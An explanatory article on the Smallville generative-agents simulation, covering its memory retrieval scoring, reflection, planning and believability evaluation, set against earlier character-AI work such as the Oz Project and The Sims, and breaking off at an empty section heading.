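# Stanford's Smallville simulation and the AI agent villages that followed it

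## Believable characters before 2023, and how they differ from agents with a purpose

Smallville is a simulated town that looks like an old video game. Researchers at Stanford University and Google built it in 2023 and put 25 characters in it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generated what each character did and said. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a run of two game days. Before it began, the researchers gave Isabella Rodriguez, a character who works in the town's café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14. Nobody scripted the invitations. Isabella invited people as she ran into them, another character asked the man she had a crush on to come along, and the party took place.

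People still cite the experiment largely because of that party. To create one with the usual methods, a game developer would have had to script tens of characters by hand, but the researchers only had to plant a single intention (a "seed"). Game companies and startups took an interest within months, according to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from the university's AI institute. Joon Sung Park, the graduate student who led the work, was more interested in simulating how large groups of people might behave.

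Park and colleagues use "agent" to mean a program that perceives a setting and acts in it, step after step. They warn in a footnote that phrases about agents doing things are shorthand. The behaviours, like those of animated Disney characters, "do not imply genuine agency". The party therefore doesn't show that Isabella wanted something and saw it through. She could have looked entirely convincing to a viewer even if her intention to hold the party had no lasting effect on her behaviour from one day to the next. The distinction between appearing to have a purpose and acting on one is much older than language models.

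### Prompts, context windows and embeddings

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, how to continue a text. Its input is called the prompt and its output the completion. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by mostly the same team, gives an example in which the prompt "Write an original social media post:" led GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, to produce a musing about a career in web development. Running the same prompt again produces a different completion, because the software picks with some randomness among the likely continuations. A completion only has to be plausible, so it can be false. GPT-3's training text predated the pandemic, and when the researchers asked it what COVID-19 was, the completion described it as an amendment to the constitution of Brazil.

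The model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so every prompt has to include anything it should take into account. A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation usually does so because its scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, pastes the earlier messages back in. The prompt can't be longer than the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. For GPT-3, that was roughly 8,000 characters, a few pages of a book.

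An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of relatedness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Software can use embeddings to search thousands of notes for those relevant to a chemistry test, even if they are worded differently, and pass over those about breakfast. In Smallville, this helped decide which memories went into the next prompt.

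### The illusion of life

"Believable" is a term from the character arts. Joseph Bates, who led the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s, opened *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994) with a passage by the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston. They wrote of "drawings that appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition" and called the effect the illusion of life. By their account, Disney's early characters only reacted to things, until someone animated a dog that came to life when it looked into the camera and snorted for no outside reason.

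Bates's group wanted that effect in characters an audience could interact with. Mateas, a member of the group, set out its philosophy in 1997 in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*. He calls a character believable if it seems lifelike, its actions make sense and it allows the viewer to suspend disbelief. Bugs Bunny, for example, is believable without being realistic. Most AI researchers judged their work by how many problems a program could solve, or how long a robot ran before it got into trouble, but the Oz group considered a character a success if viewers found it believable. The Smallville raters ranked believability in the same sense, that is, how convincing a character's behaviour looks to a human observer.

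The Oz group cared about motivation. Mateas lists self-motivation among the requirements for believability, and faults the chatbots of the time for having no goals, fears or desires that outlasted a reply. Hap, the group's language for writing characters, contained explicit goals. An author gave each goal a set of behaviours that might satisfy it, and those behaviours could open sub-goals. Success and failure spread through the resulting tree, so failing to find the car keys could make the goal of driving to work fail, and deciding to stay home would cancel the search. But Hap's designer, Bryan Loyall, warned that these goals "have no meaning in and of themselves" (quoted in Wardrip-Fruin 2008, *EP 8.4*). The software could not reason about them, and their meaning came from what the author had in mind and the behaviours the author wrote to express it.

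In practice the characters had trouble sticking to anything. The group's best-known characters were the Woggles, cartoon creatures in a landscape reminiscent of Dr. Seuss. Phoebe Sengers, a doctoral student on the project, recalled that each single behaviour (dancing, moping, follow-the-leader) was a pleasure to watch, but combining them was a nightmare. Woggles tried to fight and sleep at once. They jumped to a new activity before a viewer could make out the old one, or flipped back and forth between two. With a deadline near, the group stopped trying to make them interleave several high-level goals. Sengers later wrote an extension that made characters signal why they were switching, which addressed viewers' confusion but did not make goals last longer.

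A programming error made one of the Woggles, Shrimp, hit his head against the ground from time to time. Bates reported that viewers noticed at once, built psychological theories about Shrimp's state of mind that were "always incorrect", and found him more alive for it. Years later, part of the program behind a character called Otto froze, and the children testing it thought he was refusing to sing because he had a strong will. These are builders' anecdotes, with no control group, but in both cases people saw a motive in what was a program fault. Wardrip-Fruin adds that the glitches worked only because the behaviour around them seemed ordinary, and that a character made of nothing but glitches would have failed.

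### The Sims, scripts and cognitive architectures

The Sims, the household simulation game that inspired Smallville's design, took a simpler approach. Forbus and Wright (2001), in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims*, explain that most of a Sim's behavior is programmed into the objects around it. A toilet advertises that it relieves the bladder, and an aquarium advertises some fun. A Sim without instructions from the player picks whichever available action "maximizes their current happiness", and the object supplies the procedure for carrying it out. Forbus and Wright showed the effect of considering only current happiness by building a "Joy Booth", a reprogrammed shower that provided fun, mood and social contact. Sims returned to it repeatedly, letting their friendships weaken and losing sleep. In early versions, they kept using it until they collapsed.

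Will Wright, the game's lead designer, later recalled the opposite problem. In PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, he says that early Sims looked after their needs so well that almost anything the player did was worse than leaving them alone. To improve the game, the studio deliberately weakened this ability by making each Sim choose at random among its top few needs, which is why Sims wander off before eating the cereal they have just poured. A designer of the sequel seems to have drawn a similar lesson about time. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, players have short memories and quickly move on, and a game's AI should do the same.

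Most game characters were simpler than this, and still were in 2023. Developers wrote rules for which action follows which situation, using finite-state machines or behaviour trees. Park and colleagues grant that such rules can handle rudimentary social life. But the rules cannot cover an open world, since nobody can write a response to everything that might happen, and a character cannot carry out a procedure missing from its script.

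Cognitive architectures, an approach that Allen Newell pioneered, were more ambitious. Programmers used SOAR, the best-known in this field, to build opponents for first-person shooter games and pilots for air-combat training. A SOAR character stored symbolic structures in short-term and long-term memory, and ran in a loop of perceiving, planning and acting. Artificial characters therefore already had memories before 2023. But programmers had to write by hand every procedure a SOAR character could use, and nothing in the design could lead it to try a new one. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, removed the need to write procedures by hand and produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2. Those games have a winner, but it is hard to define a score for everyday life in a small town.

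Park told Stanford HAI that researchers had abandoned the goal of believable agents about ten years earlier because it was too difficult. In the paper's milder account, many had moved on because the existing methods, though clumsy, worked well enough for existing games.

### Social Simulacra, a crowd without a memory

Language models removed the need to write every behaviour by hand. *Social Simulacra* (2022) showed what this change alone made possible, with a tool for people designing online communities. The designer typed in the community's purpose, some rules and about ten personas, each a name and a phrase. GPT-3 expanded these into a thousand personas and wrote their posts and replies, so the designer could see what might go wrong before real people joined.

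To test how plausible the results were, Park and colleagues took 50 Reddit communities created after GPT-3's release and regenerated conversations for them from their descriptions and rules. Participants who saw a real conversation beside a generated one misidentified the real one 41% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When paid human writers produced the imitations, the error rate was 32%. For the model's conversations, it fell to 21% when the community's description and rules were removed from the prompt, so much of the effect came from giving the model that information.

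Even without a memory, these characters could pass for real people often enough that readers' guesses were close to chance, at least over a short written exchange. The prompt for each reply held the persona's phrase, the rules and the thread so far, and if the thread outgrew the context window, the software cut it from the top. One persona, Maya Smith, is "a new Ph.D. student who is working on a UIST paper" (UIST is a computing conference), and she posts that she feels stuck. Many readers would take her for a real student. But her paper exists only as that phrase, so she would make no progress on it between one post and the next.

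A character who lives in a town for days needs a record of its experiences. Park and colleagues say that in 2023 prompting alone could not condition behaviour on that much experience, because the model's context window was limited. They add that the full record can distract the model, a problem that larger windows do not automatically solve. When they summarised all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, she gave a bland answer about collaborations and a clean café. When the software selected only the relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the party. So they kept the record outside the model, as a plain-language list, and had the software choose from it for each prompt.

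### Looking purposeful and keeping a purpose

A character with a memory can, at least in principle, hold on to a goal, which Maya could not do. The Oz group's standard was not meant to judge whether it does, which depends on its behaviour over time. The four tests below are for sustained purpose, meaning a goal that keeps guiding action over days. They are working tests, not an established standard in the field, and they don't address the philosophical question of whether the agent really wants anything. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to give a birthday party on Saturday.

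*Carry-over* means that a goal still guides action after a night or a memory reset, without a person or program restating it. For example, a woman planning a party gets up the next morning and orders the cake. If her husband had to tell her at breakfast each day that she was giving a party, the purpose would be his. A note she wrote herself and thinks to look up is a harder case, and it most resembles Smallville, where ordinary software fetches the notes. It seems fair to count a goal that resurfaces from the agent's own record, but not one that the scaffold inserts into every prompt.

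*Steering* means that the agent acts differently from how it would act without the goal. For example, an agent planning a party for Saturday turns down a dinner invitation for that day that she would otherwise have accepted. If she talks about the party all week but otherwise acts exactly as usual, the goal is not steering her. Shrimp also fails this test, since whatever goal the viewers saw in him did not cause his head to move.

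*Resilience* means that the goal survives obstacles, competing demands and other agents' suggestions. If the restaurant cancels and a friend suggests going to the cinema instead, she finds another room for the party. She may change her mind for a good reason, but she would lack resilience if she dropped the party just because the cinema was the last thing anyone mentioned, much as a Woggle dropped one activity for the next.

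*Closure* means that the agent can tell when the goal is reached or should be dropped. On Sunday she stops inviting people. If she breaks a leg on Thursday, she calls it off and tells the guests. A hungry Sim has a limited form of closure, because eating fills its hunger meter and makes the fridge less appealing, though the game tracks this for the Sim.

A viewer can judge believability from a single scene, but has to watch an agent for several days to see carry-over, resilience and closure. Judging steering requires comparing the agent's behavior with what the same agent does when nobody has given it the goal.

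## April 2023: how the Smallville agents remembered, reflected and planned

The design that Park and colleagues published in April 2023 ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that developers could call from their own programs. GPT-4 already existed, but developers could use it only by invitation. Any continuity in a character's day came from the scaffold, which stored sentences, chose some of them for each prompt, and stored the model's replies. The Sims tracked hunger with a meter and Hap kept a tree of goals, but Smallville stored nearly everything about a character's past and future as sentences in plain English. Whether a goal could guide a character at a given moment therefore depended on which sentences were in the prompt.

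### The seed paragraph and the memory stream

Each of the 25 characters started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who is studying music theory. He has known Sam and Jennifer Moore, the old couple next door, for a few years, and he knows of two other neighbours he has never met. The researchers separated the phrases with semicolons, and the software stored each phrase as a separate memory before the run began. Isabella's initial memories also included her intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues describe no marker distinguishing it from other facts about her.

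These sentences are the first entries in the memory stream, a list of everything the character observes, concludes or plans. Most later entries are observations. At every step of the game, the server that runs the town adds the people and objects within a fixed visual range to each character's memory. The list also includes the character's own actions. Isabella's might record that she is setting out the pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, that she and Maria are talking about a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, and that the refrigerator is empty. Each entry contains the sentence, the time it was created and the time the software last retrieved it.

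The paper describes no way for an entry to be removed from the list. *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which proposes a different memory system, notes that Smallville's scoring of memories affects only retrieval, not forgetting. So the sentence about the party would still be in Isabella's memory stream at the end of the run. She could lose the goal only if the software stopped retrieving that sentence, or if the model ignored it when it was retrieved.

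The seed phrases have no special protection either. Park and colleagues call them starting points, and expected a character's behaviour to evolve as newer records filled the stream. This helps believability, since people change, but it also lets a character drift from the original intention.

### Choosing memories for the prompt

Retrieval begins with a query, a piece of text about the character's current situation. The software scores every memory in the stream on three components, adds the three scores, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

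The first component is recency, which falls by half a percent for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory:

recency = 0.995^h

This decay is slow. A memory untouched for a day still has a value of 0.89, and the value takes almost six days to fall to 0.5.

The language model rates each memory's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the software creates the memory. The prompt describes 1 as "purely mundane", like brushing one's teeth, and 10 as "extremely poignant", like a break-up or getting into college. The model returned 2 for cleaning up a room and 8 for asking one's crush out on a date. This scale measures emotional weight rather than usefulness for a goal, so a model that follows it would presumably rate buying napkins for a party about as low as cleaning a room. The paper doesn't describe any later revision of the rating, so a casual remark that turns out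 to matter would keep its original low number.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the query.

The three components have different ranges, so the software rescales each one across all the memories under consideration. For a component with value x, the smallest value in the set becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

scaled x = (x − min) / (max − min)

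The final score adds the three scaled values with weights (written α in the paper) that Park and colleagues all set to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, has only three memories. Isabella invited him to her party 20 hours ago, he was reading a book an hour ago, and he has just noticed an empty desk in the library. Somebody asks him about Valentine's Day and later about lunch. For simplicity, the ages of the memories are the same for both questions.

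| Memory | Hours since last access | Importance | Similarity to the party question | Score | Similarity to the lunch question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 20 | 7 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Reading | 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| Empty desk | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 2.00 |

For the party question, the invitation scores 0 for recency because it is the oldest of the three memories, 1 for importance and 1 for relevance, for a total of 2.00. Reading scores about 0.95 for recency, 0.5 for importance and 0.375 for relevance. The desk scores only on recency. When the question is about lunch, the invitation still scores 1 for importance, but its relevance score falls to 0 and it drops to last place, behind the desk.

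All three memories would fit into a prompt, so their order makes no difference in this toy case. The real stream has hundreds of records, too many to fit, so the model may never receive a memory that ranks low.

Some of the result comes from the rescaling. The three memories hardly differ in their similarity to the lunch question, yet the formula stretches their scores over the whole range from 0 to 1. The invitation's raw recency has fallen by less than 10 percent, and it gets 0 only because the other two memories are newer. If Klaus also had a memory last accessed 48 hours ago, the invitation's recency score would rise from 0 to about 0.55. How easily an agent recalls an intention therefore depends partly on what else is in its memory stream.

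Retrieving a memory also resets the time since its last access. Suppose the party question brings up only the invitation, and the lunch question comes an hour later. The invitation and the desk were then last accessed one hour ago, and reading two hours ago. On the lunch question, the invitation now scores 2.00, the same as the desk, and reading falls to 1.00. A goal that an agent retrieves often will therefore tend to be retrieved again. After a day without retrieval, its return depends mostly on a person or event prompting a query that resembles it.

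The formula also has no term for a commitment or a deadline. An invitation for five o'clock doesn't score higher at half past four than at noon, unless the query mentions it or something has brought it up since.

Tom Moreno, one of the characters, is an example of partial retrieval. When the researchers asked him about Isabella's party, he replied that he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening!" Park and colleagues explain that the software had retrieved his memory of planning that discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party, although both were in the stream.

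### The weights and the released code

The researchers released the simulation's code along with the paper. The retrieval step is in a file called retrieve.py. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, a page from the later software library Mesa-LLM, cites this file as its reference. Later accounts don't settle whether the constants in the file match those in the paper. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that all three weights in the release are 1, which would agree with the paper. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, and a decay of 0.99 per step instead of 0.995 per hour. It presents these values as its own adaptation, so they aren't evidence of what the Smallville release contains. The values needed to reproduce the original behaviour are best taken from the file itself.

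The choice of weights matters. With the coding-agent values, and counting hours as steps, the invitation in the example would score 5.00 on the party question, against 2.60 for reading and 0.50 for the desk. Under equal weights, it led reading by only 0.18. The order on the lunch question would stay the same, with the desk first at 3.50 and the invitation last at 2.00.

Park and colleagues did not derive the original weights from data, and *Learning What to Remember* criticises the weights for being fixed and set by hand. Park and colleagues list tuning the three components as future work. They justify their choice only by saying that there are many ways to build a retrieval function and that these three components were effective together.

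### Reflection

Raw observations are a poor basis for some ordinary judgements. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks Klaus which of the people he knows he would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, Klaus chose Wolfgang, his neighbour in the college dorm, because he ran into him most often, even though they only ever saw each other in passing. To give a better answer, Klaus would have to notice that he spends hours on a research project, that Maria puts similar effort into her own research in another field, and that they therefore have something in common.

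The software gets the model to produce such conclusions through reflection. It keeps a running total of the importance ratings of recent events and starts reflection when the total exceeds 150. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, or seventy-six rated 2. The agents reflected two or three times a day.

A round has three steps. First, the software gives the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them about the people they describe. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

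Next, the software uses each question as a query and retrieves relevant memories, which can include earlier reflections.

Finally, the software gives the model those memories as a numbered list and prompts it for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The software stores the insight as a new memory, with pointers to the cited records.

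Reflections go into the same stream as observations, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. This forms a tree, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above. Klaus chose Maria when his memory included reflections.

The citations let a researcher trace an insight back to the events behind it, but the paper describes no step that checks whether the cited records support the insight. A wrong insight would enter the memory stream like any other memory and could become evidence for later ones.

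Reflection can help a goal persist. Forty separate records of Klaus taking notes, visiting the library and talking to a librarian are hard to retrieve together, but a single sentence about his dedication to research can summarize them all, and it will resemble many more queries than any one record would. If Isabella's goal were stored as a reflection about how much she enjoys bringing people together, it would probably be retrieved more often than the instruction to hold a party.

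However, a reflection of this kind describes what somebody is like. The statement that Klaus is dedicated to his research doesn't include how much of the paper he has written or which chapter comes next. The prompt elicits questions about the people in the records and their relationships. A question like "What does Isabella still have to do before Thursday?" would come up only if the model happened to generate it. Accumulated emotional weight triggers reflection, so a quiet day of preparation would produce fewer reflections than a day of quarrels and confessions, even if the preparation mattered more.

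### The plan for the day

Park and colleagues found that a language model without a plan could make an agent repeat himself. When they gave the model Klaus's background and the time and asked what he should do now, it had him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. Each answer suited his description and the time of day, but together they gave him three lunches in an hour. The researchers concluded that optimising for believability in the moment sacrifices believability over time.

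To remedy this, they had the model write a schedule in advance. Each entry in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. For example, one entry has Klaus reading and taking notes for his paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes from nine in the morning. With a plan, he had lunch with a book at Hobbs Cafe at noon, worked in the library from one o'clock and took a walk in the park at three.

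The software builds the plan from the top down. It first gives the model a summary of the character and of what the character did the day before. Eddy Lin's prompt describes him as a friendly 19-year-old who studies music theory and composition, is excited about a new piece he is writing for a class, and wants to spend more hours on it in the coming days. The prompt then lists what he did on Tuesday, from getting up at seven to getting ready for bed around ten. It ends with the opening words of Wednesday's plan and the number 1, and the model continues the plan from there.

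The first outline of the day has five to eight blocks. Eddy gets up at eight, goes to classes at ten, works on his composition from one to five, has dinner at half past five, and finishes his school assignments before going to bed by eleven. The software stores these blocks in the memory stream and has the model divide them into hours. Eddy now brainstorms ideas at one and takes a break at four before polishing the piece. The model then divides the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, so the break at four becomes a snack, a short walk from 4:05, and tidying the workspace at 4:50. Because plans tend to change, the software works out the fine detail only for the near future.

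The extra detail makes the characters more interesting to watch. A painter who gathers materials, mixes paint, takes breaks and cleans up is more lifelike than one who stands at an easel for four hours without moving.

The first planning prompt also determines whether a goal carries over to the next day. Eddy's prompt includes his goal of having more time for his composition, and the resulting plan gives it four hours in the afternoon. This is the clearest route from a goal to an action in the design. However, Eddy is a composition student with a class project, so the plan might have included some of those hours anyway. Showing that the goal affected the plan would require generating the same Wednesday without the sentence about wanting more time, to see whether the four hours disappeared. The paper does not report that comparison.

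The three lunches are also a problem of closure. Without a plan, the prompt didn't include the fact that Klaus had already eaten. The plan prevents repeated lunches by scheduling lunch once, followed by the library, but it doesn't check whether he has eaten. If something kept him from the café at noon, he would still go to the library at one, hungry, unless the model revised the plan in response to the missed meal. A timetable is a good substitute for closure when each activity takes about as long as expected and can't really fail, which is true of most activities in Smallville. A party is harder to handle this way because it needs guests.

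### Reacting to events

At every time step, the software records what the character perceives and prompts the model to decide whether the character should continue with its plan or react. Without this check, a character would keep to its schedule and walk past a burning stove. Most observations don't call for a reaction, such as when a painter at work keeps observing an easel.

Park and colleagues describe a case in which John comes home early from work on February 13 and sees Eddy walking around the garden. The prompt contains the summary of John's character, the time, his current status and the observation. It also contains a short account of relevant memories: Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for class, and likes to walk around the garden when he's thinking about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. The model's completion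 suggests that John could ask Eddy about the composition.

To produce the account of relevant memories, the software runs two retrieval queries, one about the observer's relationship with whoever is in view and one restating what that person or thing is doing. Both queries are based on what the character has just seen, not on what the character was trying to achieve. When Isabella notices a customer, the software looks up her relationship with that customer and what the customer is doing. The party can get into the prompt if the two of them have talked about it before, or if it is part of the summary of her character. Otherwise the prompt doesn't mention the party, even though she could invite the customer.

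If the character does react, the software has the model rewrite the plan from that time onwards. The paper's appendix lists changing only the necessary parts of a plan as a possible improvement, which suggests that the existing version redid the rest of the day. Replanning lets characters respond to events, but it also makes their plans easier to disrupt. A chat at two o'clock could remove an afternoon of decorating the café from the schedule, unless something in the new planning prompt led the model to put it back. Replanning can also help a goal, since a character who has just heard about a party can make room for it the same day.

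### Dialogue

When an agent reacts by talking to someone, the software generates the conversation one utterance at a time. To produce John's opening line, it prompts the model with his character summary, his memories about Eddy and his intention to ask about the composition. John greets Eddy and asks how the project is going. The software then treats John's approach as an event for Eddy to react to. It retrieves Eddy's memories about his father and about the last thing John said, adds the dialogue so far, and prompts the model for a reply. Eddy answers that the project is going well and that the walks help him clear his head. The conversation continues until one of them decides to end it.

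Each agent in a conversation draws on its own memory stream, so it can pass on only what it has recorded or what the model invents. The researchers describe one morning in the Lin household when Eddy tells John that he has a composition due that week and is having a lot of fun with it. After he leaves, Mei gets up and asks whether he has gone to school, and John tells her about the composition. Nobody had scripted that exchange. Invitations to the party could spread through the town in the same way, because both participants store a memory of each conversation.

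It is also easiest to overestimate an agent's sense of purpose from its dialogue. Eddy mentions the composition because the software retrieved it for that turn, after John had brought it up. He would answer just as fluently if he hadn't written a note all afternoon. The block from one to five in his plan matters more for steering him than anything he says about the composition in the garden.

### Turning words into movement

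The model outputs sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", but the game needs a position on a map. To connect the two, Park and colleagues represented the town as a tree, with the whole world at the root, then areas such as houses and cafés, then rooms, then objects. The software can turn any part of the tree into English, so a stove under a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen".

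Each character has its own, smaller version of the tree. It starts with the character's home, workplace and usual shops, and grows as the character explores. If somebody changes a room while a character is away, that character's copy stays out of date until the character returns.

For Eddy's short walk, the software prompts the model for the best place to go. The prompt places him in his bedroom, lists the rooms of the Lin family's house and the other places he knows (a park, two shops, Hobbs Cafe and a pub), and includes a preference for staying in the current area if the activity is possible there. The model picks the house. The software then prompts for an area within the house, and the model picks the garden. This continues down the tree until it reaches a place with nothing below it. A standard video-game path-finding algorithm then walks the figure there.

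When an agent acts on an object, the software calls the model again to determine what happens to the object. When Isabella makes espresso for a customer, for example, the coffee machine's status changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Users can also edit these statuses by hand. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and remade her breakfast. When a user gave her a leaking shower, she fetched tools from the living room and tried to fix it. Viewers see the town from above, with small figures walking about under emojis. The software has the model translate each action into a couple of these symbols, and viewers can click on a character to read the sentences.

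The town's physical environment rarely gets in a character's way. The coffee machine brews because the language model generated that result, and there is no physics simulation to override it. Café decorations fall down only if a user or the model writes that they did. So the obstacles a character might face are mostly other characters' schedules and suggestions, and its own failures to retrieve memories.

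### Where a goal could live

A goal could reach the model in several ways, most obviously through the seed sentence, which stays in the memory stream and can be added to a prompt when the query resembles it.

A second route is the character summary, the paragraph that opens many of the prompts above, which Park and colleagues describe as a summary of the character's overall goals and disposition. To write it, the software runs three retrieval queries, about the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. The model condenses the results, and the software adds the character's name, age and traits. Because many prompts use the summary, the software stores it and updates it only at intervals.

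The summary is the best place for a goal. The model receives the summary whenever it plans the day, decides whether to react, starts a conversation or picks a location, so a goal included there doesn't have to be retrieved again each time. But a goal enters the summary only if one of the three retrievals picks it up, and none of them is a direct query for what the character intends to do. Eddy's composition fits easily under occupation and progress. Isabella's daily occupation is working in a café, and a one-off party might or might not be retrieved alongside it.

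The summary is also hard to classify as carry-over, since a goal in it counts if the model condensed it from the character's own memories, but not if the text is fixed. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the code in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and their description suggests that at least some of the text was fixed. In the version they use for student exercises, every prompt includes a "scratch" file with the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle. A character who stays friendly for two days because the word "friendly" is in every prompt has not shown persistence. The same would apply to a plan to hold a party if somebody had written it into that file.

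A goal can also carry over to the next day through the summary of the previous day. If Isabella spends February 13 decorating the café, the summary of that day will presumably mention it, and the model will have that information when it writes her plan for the 14th. This works well for a goal that a character pursues every day, but badly for one with gaps. If a character agrees on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday and does nothing about it in between, Friday's summary would not mention it. The promise would reach Saturday's plan only if the character summary included it or a query happened to retrieve it. Smallville's run lasted two game days, and Isabella was busy with the party on the day before it, so her goal had no such gap.

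A user can also give a character a goal by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the character more likely to treat the message as a directive. When a user told John this way that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. A goal can count even if it was supplied from outside, as Isabella's was by the researchers. Carry-over concerns whether the character keeps pursuing the goal after the user stops prompting it. Park and colleagues report John's conversations with his family, but not whether he was still campaigning the next day.

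Plans and reflections also hold goals for a while, as entries in the same stream. But the paper describes no separate list of goals, no step that checks a character's progress towards a goal, and no test for whether it is complete. Hap's goal tree had a crude version of all this, but its behaviours had to be written by hand. Park and colleagues gave up this goal tracking in exchange for characters who could respond to things nobody had anticipated. The language model had to infer from a handful of sentences what was still worth doing.

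The model can often recognize that an intention has been carried out. If a prompt contains both the intention to hold a party on February 14 and a record of the party, a competent model should conclude that the party is over. But the design doesn't guarantee that the prompt will contain both. Had the run continued to February 15, the original intention would still have been in Isabella's memory stream with its initial importance rating, and whether she began inviting people again would have depended on what else the software retrieved that morning.

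## The 2023 interview experiment and what its ratings measured

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters to find out which parts of the software made them convincing, since a viewer can't tell this from watching Isabella invite guests. They then switched off parts of the design and asked the same questions again. They reasoned that a character could answer well only if the software retrieved the right memories and the model drew sensible conclusions from them. They measured believability, which Bates and other earlier builders of such characters had also aimed for.

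### Five sets of answers

The researchers interviewed the characters at the end of a two-day run of the full design. They asked each one 25 questions, five in each of five categories. For self-knowledge, they had the character introduce itself or describe a typical weekday. For memory, they asked who another character was or who was running in the election, and for plans, they asked what the character would be doing at a given hour. For reactions, they described small emergencies such as a burning breakfast. Reflection questions called for a judgement about somebody, such as what to give an acquaintance for her birthday.

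The language model produced four sets of answers. For the first, it could draw on the character's whole memory stream of observations, plans and reflections. The other three came from ablations, versions of a system with parts switched off to show what they contribute. One had no reflections, another had neither reflections nor plans, and the last had no access to the memory stream at all. Park and colleagues treated this last version as equivalent to the best earlier language-model characters.

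Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the fifth set of answers. The researchers hired a different worker for each of the 25 characters to watch a replay of the character's two days, look through the memory stream and answer in the character's voice. Park read every worker's description of a typical weekday and had new workers redo four sets of answers that were incoherent or out of character. The researchers wanted to check that their design reached a basic level of competence, and they say these answers don't represent the best a person could do.

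A separate group of 100 people then judged the answers. Each rater watched a replay of one randomly chosen character's life and could read all of that character's memory stream. The rater saw one random question from each category, with answers from all five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable. The raters were adults in the United States, recruited online for $15 an hour, and the task took about half an hour. At Smallville's speed of roughly one game minute per second, two full days would take 48 minutes, so the raters presumably saw the replay sped up or in part.

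This arrangement left few raters for each character. The 25 characters and 25 questions made 625 combinations, and the raters looked at 500 between them. Only about four raters would have been assigned Isabella. The analysis also used one ranking per rater, covering all five categories together, so there is no separate result for the plan questions, and readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the design was much better at answering those than at introducing itself in character.

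### Turning rankings into ratings

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating players on Xbox Live. It works like the Elo ratings in chess but can handle games with more than two players. The five sources of answers were the players, and each rater's ranking counted as the result of one game. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ.

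| Source of the answers | μ | σ | Chance that the full design ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | 0.72 | |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Bare model, no memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The percentages aren't in the paper. They come from a formula in the TrueSkill documentation for the chance that one player beats another:

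P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The constant β describes how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Its usual default is 25/6, or about 4.17, as in the TrueSkill code on the software documentation site Docs.rs. The paper doesn't state which settings the researchers used, but the five ratings average 25.3, close to TrueSkill's default starting rating of 25, which is consistent with the default settings.

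Between the full design and the version without reflections, the difference in μ is 3.01 and the square root is about 5.98. Dividing gives 0.50, and Φ(0.50) is 0.69. So a rater comparing only these two sources would prefer the full design about seven times in ten, and the version without reflections the other three.

Giving the bare model access to observations raised its rating by 4.43, adding plans raised it by another 1.24, and adding reflections raised it by another 3.01. The gain from plans corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons against the version with observations alone. But only one question in five concerned plans, and a model given a record of what Klaus did yesterday can often predict what he will do today. The interview was therefore a weak test of the component most likely to keep a character's behavior consistent over time. The researchers added the components only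 in this order, so the experiment doesn't show how much reflections would have helped without plans.

These ratings are relative. The full design's 29.89 means that raters preferred its answers to the other four sets. They could have produced the same ranking even if they had found all five sets unconvincing.

### The effect size and the significance test

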